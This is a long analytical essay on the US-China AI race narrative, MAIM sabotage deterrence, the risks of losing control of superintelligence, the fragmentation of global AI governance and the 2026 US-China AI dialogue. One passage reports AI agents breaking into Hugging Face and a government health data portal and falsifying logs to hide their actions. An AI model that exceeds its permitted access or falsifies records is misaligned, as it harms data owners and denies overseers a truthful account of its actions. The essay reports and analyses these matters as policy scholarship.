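In 2017, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the story of an AI race carried its own dangers, in addition to those of a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

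He made the case about China in more detail with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, in The Wire China in 2025. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. AGI was not a national target, and most of the influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would reach it. They concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies. They wrote before the advances of 2026, which may have changed some of those advisers' minds.

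*The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson's Lawfare essay, makes a different argument, which would hold even if China were trying hard to win. They argue that military AI is a steady accumulation of abilities with no finish line, so a country could "win" for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They also think racing ahead pulls the rival along, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies leak slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chips. Those depend on factories and craft knowledge, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public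 access to models and researchers who change jobs. But training the largest models takes a great many chips, so a lead in compute can survive even if ideas leak quickly.

### Signs that China is racing after all

Alibaba is the clearest exception. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap to superintelligence and said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud computing over three years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create AGI, and Zhipu's leaders have similar ambitions. Chinese labs are close enough to the frontier to make these goals credible.

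Chinese AI companies have much smaller budgets than American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. That averages about $160 billion each, roughly nine times the yearly amount of Alibaba's original pledge. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings concludes that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and robots instead, partly because they lack the chips to do anything else.

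The Chinese state is more involved in the pursuit of AGI than its critics in Washington are sometimes told. The think tank CSET argues that Beijing is spreading AI through the economy while also funding several routes to AGI. These include the large language models that American labs favour, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world and which several leading Chinese scientists consider the most likely path. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation of the plan, supports this. It includes a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science, well away from the clause on general AI.

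Other passages of the plan are openly competitive. It calls for China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", and Chorzempa notes that it borrows the military image of storming fortified positions. It also calls for China to explore building ultra-large computing clusters, which would be as useful to a crash programme as to industry. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan gives priority to the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that the state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment.

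In its chapter on core technologies, China's plan pledges "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and similar goods that the country now has to buy from abroad. The next section covers AI, along with quantum technology and biotechnology, in much calmer language. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) makes this part of the plan sound more alarming than it is by saying that China is pledging "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields.

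The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a state can race without announcing it. The Manhattan Project appeared in no published plan, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A government that had secretly decided to build superintelligence might publish the same documents about factories and schools that China has published.

But secrecy would be especially hard for China, where compute is scarce and companies rent part of it abroad. A project large enough to matter would take chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and their customers, their rivals and the foreign companies that rent them compute would notice the shortage. The chance of a hidden crash programme in late 2026 is therefore probably low. It will rise as Huawei makes more chips, and a government that already has a national computing network and very large clusters could start such a programme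 much faster than one that has to build them.

### Would China race whatever America did?

The forum post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that many supporters of racing don't claim China is racing now, only that it would sooner or later, whatever Washington did. If they are right, tough American talk does no harm, but if China's choices depend on America's, such talk may lead China to race when it otherwise wouldn't.

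Chips are the best test so far, because Washington moved first there and China's response is on record. Grace Werner recounts in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that after the American controls, Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo writes that the Five-Year Plan from before the controls treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while the new one is much more about security and self-reliance.

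The fund, however, was the third of its kind in ten years, and the first came well before the 2022 controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, and American policy made the effort more urgent and much easier to justify.

Superintelligence is a different case. American companies and officials have talked for years about beating China to it, but Beijing's official response still amounts to less than half a sentence. So far, this talk has not started a race. That counts against the prediction that talk alone would start one, and also against the claim that China would race regardless, since China has had years to begin.

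Chinese leaders may respond more to events than to speeches. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says they often let a new technology industry grow until a problem becomes conspicuous and then step in abruptly, as they did with the big internet companies. If they treated the AI race the same way, a quiet policy could change within months of a shock. An American cyberattack using a model that China couldn't match would be such a shock, and a convincing American claim that AI had begun to improve itself might be another. The heads of American labs now say something close to that in public.

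### How American language lands in China

Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

An official in Beijing who proposed compulsory testing would have to explain why Chinese companies should accept it while the United States removes its own rules to dominate those companies. Senator Cruz raises the same objection to American rules, with the countries swapped.

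Chinese suspicion also extends to AI safety itself. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain the country. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but in the same remarks he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has given Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. It justified its chip controls and blacklists on national security grounds, and it blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute. The international network of government AI safety institutes also left out Chinese institutions. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to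 AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

Even so, Chinese work on safety has grown. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, counts about 60% more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Concordia also finds that officials who used to worry mainly about what chatbots might say now worry about what AI agents might do. China set up a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes in February 2025, and the Five-Year Plan calls for research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside.

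American race talk was loudest in these same months, so it evidently didn't stop Chinese scientists from studying the problem. It may have had more effect on rules. The evidence for that is thin, a single remark at a meeting in Shanghai, but the remark matches what officials say about containment. Chinese companies' safety practice also lags well behind the research. By Concordia's count, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model in the past year. Anthropic's earlier figure was three of 13, which suggests some improvement, though the two lists of companies differ.

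Safety advocates who back the United States therefore have some influence in Beijing, whether they want it or not. When they tell Congress that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, Chinese officials can read the testimony. Werner points out that an official who believed it, and whose country was behind, could sensibly either try to catch up by any available means, including theft, or try to stop the leader.

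### Deterrence by sabotage

The second response is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that any great power threatened with domination by a rival's AI would sabotage the project before it was finished. Because each state knows this about the others, none should dare to rush to build superintelligence. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the AI powers.

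The threats escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's labs. It could then secretly sabotage training runs through hackers or insiders, openly attack the power supply and cooling of data centres with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep this from ending in a general war, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities and make them easier to inspect. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such attacks.

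MAIM appeals to people on both sides of the argument about backing the strongest state because it is meant to restrain a leading state that sees no need to restrain itself, and it doesn't require trust. But mutual assured destruction works by retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a government has to attack first, against a project that hasn't harmed anyone yet. This raises three problems that were less serious with nuclear weapons.

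The proposal depends on sabotage working, but spoiling one training run would set a lab back by weeks or months. The lab would keep its staff, methods and earlier models, and could start again. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. China would have to destroy roughly 86% of American compute to bring the two countries level, based on Epoch AI's estimates. It could instead attack only the leading lab's largest sites, but at least two other labs are close behind. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply to the proposal *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

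A government also has to see the danger in time to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI system that has begun to speed up its own development might look from outside like a busy data centre. A government that waits for clear proof may act too late, and one that acts on a hint may attack a harmless project. Spies inside the labs could help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors count on them, but American officials and safety researchers both want much tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. Each such improvement makes it harder for Beijing to tell whether an American project has become dangerous.

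Sabotage also risks escalation. A secret hack that spoils a training run might pass as a software bug, but an attack that nobody notices doesn't deter anybody. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an act of war against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Between these extremes, each side would have to guess how the other would respond and how far the other's AI had advanced. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks what would have to change before the threat could count as deterrence.

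These objections are strong against MAIM as a plan for keeping the peace but weaker against it as a forecast, because a government that feared permanent defeat might try sabotage even if it thought success unlikely. In that case, a large American lead would provoke attacks without the stability that MAIM is supposed to provide.

### Overtaken, at war or out of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall and colleagues, October 2026) describes three risks for a country that races: losing, provoking a war, and winning but then losing control of the AI it has built.

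America could lose the race because its lead depends partly on China's apparent restraint. If American talk provokes Beijing into a real contest, the United States will face a rival that puts its whole state behind the effort, with more spying, faster construction of power plants and data centres, and chips taken from other uses. Triolo, whom Rendall and colleagues cite on this point, has also argued that an American win is not guaranteed. Supporters of racing reply that China's shortage of chips would keep it behind for years, whatever it decided. That is probably true for the next year or two, but the argument weakens as Chinese chip production grows.

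Rendall and colleagues are more careful about predicting war than some who warn of it. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but there are good reasons to doubt that this would happen over superintelligence. It doesn't exist yet, and many officials still regard it as science fiction. An attack might fail. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either starting a war over something that looks like office work. There is some historical support for this doubt. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it had a bomb, and President Johnson decided against it.

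The counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might take a similar risk if it became clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. AI might also seem to threaten a country's nuclear deterrent, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence work. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, and Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network. Even so, a government that feared losing its deterrent could put its forces on hair-trigger alert. A weaker one might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to launch missiles if the country's leaders were dead, is a precedent.

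If China concluded that it could never catch up, it would also have a reason to cut off Taiwan's supply of chips to everyone. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses grow together, until a cornered China looks for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Losing the supply would hurt American labs more than Chinese ones, because they depend more on the newest chips. Nobody knows how much this would weigh with Beijing against the damage a war over Taiwan would do, and Beijing claimed the island long before anyone worried about AI.

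Officials who dismiss superintelligence won't start a war to prevent it, but they won't take precautions against losing control of it either. If an adviser convinces them only that the winner takes everything, they gain a reason to start a war and still have no reason to take precautions. To reduce the danger, the adviser also has to persuade them of the risk of losing control, in Beijing as much as in Washington.

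Rendall and colleagues think that a leading country that finds a way to align superintelligence has a selfish reason to share the method unilaterally, because no government gains if its rival loses control of such a system. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while methods that make an AI do what its owners want also make it more useful to an army. American officials would have to decide which safety methods they could share without shortening their lead, and Chinese officials would have to believe that the offer was not a trap.

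## What national framing does to global governance

International bodies exist partly to get around this kind of suspicion, by putting an organisation that neither rival controls in charge of rules and evidence. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted that governments would move in the opposite direction, and called the result "AI nationalism".

### Hogarth's forecast

In his essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth gave three reasons why governments would start to treat AI as a matter of national power. AI would enrich whichever country had the leading companies while destroying jobs elsewhere, it would produce new weapons, and it might speed up science so much that one country pulled ahead in everything. He expected governments to subsidise national champions, block foreign takeovers and perhaps nationalise firms, and he thought the extra money would make powerful AI arrive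 sooner. Countries without a champion would become customers, and Hogarth quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought most of them would become economically dependent on either China or the United States.

Hogarth didn't want this to happen. He hoped AI would become a global public good, like GPS, under an organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the UN. But he thought smaller countries should build up their own AI companies first, because the stronger they were, the better the chance that AI would eventually be shared. He borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others.

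Most of his forecast has held up, but he wrongly predicted that Washington would leave Google and Amazon alone because it needed them against China. It has since sued both for abusing their market power, so competition with China doesn't always stop it from enforcing antitrust law.

*The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) narrows the term "AI nationalism" to policies that hamper other countries' AI, whether or not anyone intended that, and leaves out policies that only build up AI at home. This definition is more useful here because a government can fund its own labs without making it harder to agree on international rules, but it can't easily cut off other countries' access to chips without doing so.

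### Why the summits agree on so little

When governments believe one country must win, a promise to slow down looks like help for the other side. They then sign statements that require nothing of them and avoid agreements that would constrain them. Four international AI summits have each produced a non-binding statement.

| Summit | What the statement was mainly about | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
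| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Countries should define when a model's risks become severe | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More countries should share in AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley summit drew 28 countries and the European Union. The Seoul statement came closest to a limit on frontier models, but China did not join it. In Paris, Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, which Britain said was vague on global governance and national security.

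Both powers returned to sign the New Delhi declaration, as did every member of the G7, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and a later count reached 91. The signatories made no concrete commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. New Delhi drew the most signatures of the four summits but achieved less on safety than Bletchley.

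The race is only part of the explanation. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for a country with hardly any data centres, but a body that followed its member governments' wishes might do little about frontier AI even if Washington and Beijing were on good terms.

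On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

The race with China is a weaker argument against international rules than against American ones. A rule that binds only American labs could shrink the US lead, but an international rule would bind Chinese labs too. To reject an international rule because of the race, Trump would have to believe that China would cheat, or that the leader has more to lose when everyone slows down. Either could be true, but both are reasons to negotiate over inspections and terms, and he ruled out international rules altogether.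 He has been more willing to deal with China bilaterally, through the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

### Suspicion of a panel that writes reports

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, but it can't regulate anything. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, Newsday reported.

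The American delegate called the panel an overreach and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This misdescribes the panel but is a sensible guess about where its reports might lead. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed a climate treaty two years later, so an official who doesn't want an AI treaty has reason to be wary.

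Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, an expert nominated by Russia who, Ukraine said, helped run a state-owned Russian bank.

The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. It said governments need evidence before they act but may not get clear evidence until it is too late. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). An American president could have cited that statement to press China for limits.

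### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile built its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. That autumn Xi Jinping promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump had left before the leaders met, as Dawn reported in *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. A month later the number had risen to 38, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

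WAICO's founders say they want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

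American officials have some grounds for seeing WAICO as a tool of Chinese influence. China proposed and hosts it, and it gives Chinese companies an obvious way to win customers for their open-weight models. But its training courses pose little threat, and Washington has made the organisation more attractive by voting against the UN's alternative.

For anyone worried about loss of control, the bigger weakness is the principle of sovereignty behind it. In a paper for the UN in July, China argued that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in developing AI. Taken literally, that would rule out foreign inspection of a Chinese lab. The American delegate also began her objection to the UN panel by citing sovereignty, and the New Delhi signatories listed respect for it among their principles. Washington and Beijing disagree about who should host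 the world's AI institutions, but neither has offered to let such an institution inspect its labs.

### Evidence the rest of the world can't see

Hogarth expected leading labs and countries to "go dark", publishing less to avoid helping criminals and hostile states. He thought this would favour whoever was already biggest. Companies were the first to do this, as when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and refused to disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. The US government has since kept secrets too, including the NSA's classified test of hacking ability and the unpublished framework for reviewing new models.

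The UN panel works from existing research, so it can't weigh results that only the US government and a few labs have seen. Its warnings about frontier AI will tend to be vaguer than what officials with access to those results already know, and to come later.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in cryptography but not their methods, which is a reasonable model for other dangerous findings. National framing does harm by leading officials to withhold any result a rival could use, rather than only those that are dangerous to publish. That includes almost any good safety method, because such methods also make AI more useful.

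China may be moving the same way. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models. Such limits would hurt safety research, because researchers outside the big American labs rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models, whose internals they can study.

### Pressure to pick a side

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on chips, critical minerals and the rest of the AI supply chain. About 25 countries have joined. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser American statement on AI opportunity. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling those 35 governments that they could not also belong to rival initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Reuters could not establish whether or when the department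 would send it.

The letter was aimed mainly at Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister signed up to Pax Silica in Washington three weeks before the WAICO ceremony in Shanghai, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI explains that Kazakhstan needs both suppliers because it doesn't make the technology it wants, and that it would also like a say in the rules. The country has large mineral reserves to trade. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan pushed back against the American demand.

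On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. These are sensible subjects for allies to discuss, but they have little to do with whether anyone can control the AI that the supply chains help produce. A government that gave up WAICO for Pax Silica would change its suppliers but would not gain any safety rules.

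The other response to this pressure is to build one's own systems. The shutdown of Fable 5 gave Indian companies a good reason to consider this. But governments also want home-grown technology for other reasons. The European Commission proposed the EU's Chips Act eight months before America's 2022 chip controls, although Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that the controls spurred the EU into passing it.

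### Which way research ties run

Scientists choose their partners more freely than ministers do, so their choices are another way to see whether the world is splitting. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year, it counts how often researchers in every pair of countries wrote papers together or cited each other.

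Raw counts of joint papers are misleading because big countries publish more. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisian researchers wrote 52, but these made up 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and his co-authors therefore generated random versions of each year's network in which every country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. They scored each real link by how far it was above or below the random level, followed the scores from 2000 to 2021, and grouped the pairs of countries whose scores changed in similar ways.

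Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries, and China with 17, mostly neighbours and long-standing partners. Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers grew in absolute terms over the two decades, but fell further below the level that the size of the two countries would predict.

Among the 30 countries that publish most, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, and Gallo and colleagues see them as possible bridges between the two.

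The race story shouldn't be blamed for all of this. The data on AI papers end in 2021, before the chip controls and most of the current rhetoric. By the same measure, the biggest research countries in Europe, such as France and Italy, also drifted apart, though they are not in an arms race with one another. Some of the gap between the United States and China may be typical of large research systems, although the results held up under two other ways of randomising the network.

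India, Singapore and South Korea signed the San Francisco declaration in November 2026, after their AI researchers had spent two decades moving closer to China. If Washington demanded loyalty in science as it does in supply chains, it would be asking these partners to reverse much of that shift.

### Were global bodies any better before?

People who back the leading state can fairly say there was little global governance to damage. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, three years before China's AI plan alarmed Washington, and had produced no treaty ten years later. In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The commission that the UN launched that week includes executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese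 company ZTE, and its job is to widen access to AI, not to regulate it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, complains that the UN's push for rapid adoption may make poorer countries even more dependent on a few foreign firms.

Rivalry also hasn't always stopped the two powers from cooperating at the UN. In 2024, well after the chip controls began, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it. Neither was binding. In 2025 the American government changed, and the new one also pulled out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, where there is no race to win. Trump would probably have disliked a UN panel on AI even if China had no AI industry.

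A better argument for working in Washington is that a leading state's rules can spread without a treaty. Europe's data protection law spread this way because companies wanted European customers and other governments copied the text. Scott notes that the EU hopes to repeat this with AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and eventually China followed. If Congress made American labs test their models, everyone who uses those models would benefit without the need for a UN vote.

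Looser rules can spread in the same way. Gallo and colleagues suggest that America's retreat from regulation in 2025 may have contributed to delays in Europe's rules. The spread of rules is therefore a reason to help the leading state only if that state is likely to adopt rules worth copying, and nearly everything it now asks of its labs is voluntary.

Agreement among a few capable states may also matter more than universal membership. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere among themselves, and most other countries signed afterwards. France and China refused, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere for years after the ban. The United States and China have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so a deal between them would cover most of what matters. But it would have similar gaps, because Chinese labs rent chips in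 third countries and anyone can download an open-weight model.

### What middle powers can do

Those holes give other countries some leverage. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) points to what medium-sized powers can offer in a bargain, such as Saudi Arabia's energy and India's engineers. Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories give their countries more leverage. Washington courts these countries because it can't build the supply chain alone, so they could ask for something in return, such as safety test results for models trained on chips they help to make.

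Hogarth's own career suggests a cheaper way for a country to gain influence than the national champions he recommended in 2018. In 2023 he became the first chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which persuaded leading American labs to let it test models before release. Britain got that access because it was good at testing, even though its frontier lab, DeepMind, belongs to Google.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He expected to find rival blocs but found much the same priorities everywhere, pursued by different means. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC relies on officials keeping the final say. Turbov thinks governments could accept each other's methods as equivalent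 without adopting identical rules.

ASEAN has used this flexibility to work with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on China's governance initiative and with Delhi on skills and infrastructure, without fully adopting any country's model. Singapore, a member, hosted a meeting in 2025 where researchers from leading American labs and Chinese universities agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research, while their governments agreed on little.

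This approach has limits. ASEAN works by consensus, its guide to AI governance is voluntary, and none of its members trains frontier models. The shared priorities that Turbov found, such as data protection and help for workers, would do almost nothing to stop a lab in California from losing control of its AI. The members are also already split, with Indonesia and Laos in WAICO and Singapore in the American group. Eleven countries can refuse to pick a side at less risk than Kazakhstan can, but only if they stay together.

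ASEAN's best opportunity is probably its data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia host American chips that Chinese labs want to rent, which gives them some say over companies from both countries. They could agree to identify the customers behind very large training runs, require safety tests for those runs and report serious accidents to Washington and Beijing. They would have to move quickly, because Washington now decides which of those data centres get the chips under the November export rule.

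## Safety agreements between rivals that keep competing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI accidents and to hold regular talks on the risks, while continuing to compete. A warning from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, is useful only if officials in Washington and Beijing are ready to receive it. Supporters of this middle course want the United States to use its power to bargain for safety now, without waiting until it has won the competition.

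### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Under Trump the two governments held no official talks on AI until 2026.

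Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that the US promoted the deals it had made, while China promoted a doctrine. A few days later, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

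Over the summer, accidents became as pressing a worry as misuse. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing a formal way for Washington and Beijing to warn each other about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

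The summit in Washington later that month produced two written commitments. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same two items but uses the term AI. It also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces will conclude as soon as possible.

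| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mostly trade deals | A formal dialogue on governing AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, on television: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

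Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two leaders also differed on the purpose of the talks. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, and that he and Xi hadn't spent much time on the subject (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*).

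On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

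Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks just before the September summit, which is presumably why both governments called the November session the "next" one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, records Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety and an intention to write an "action plan" for the whole relationship, but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published results from a session or said that the incident channel is working.

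The most concrete news from Shenzhen came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement Bessent described goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which was in writing but covered only nuclear weapons.

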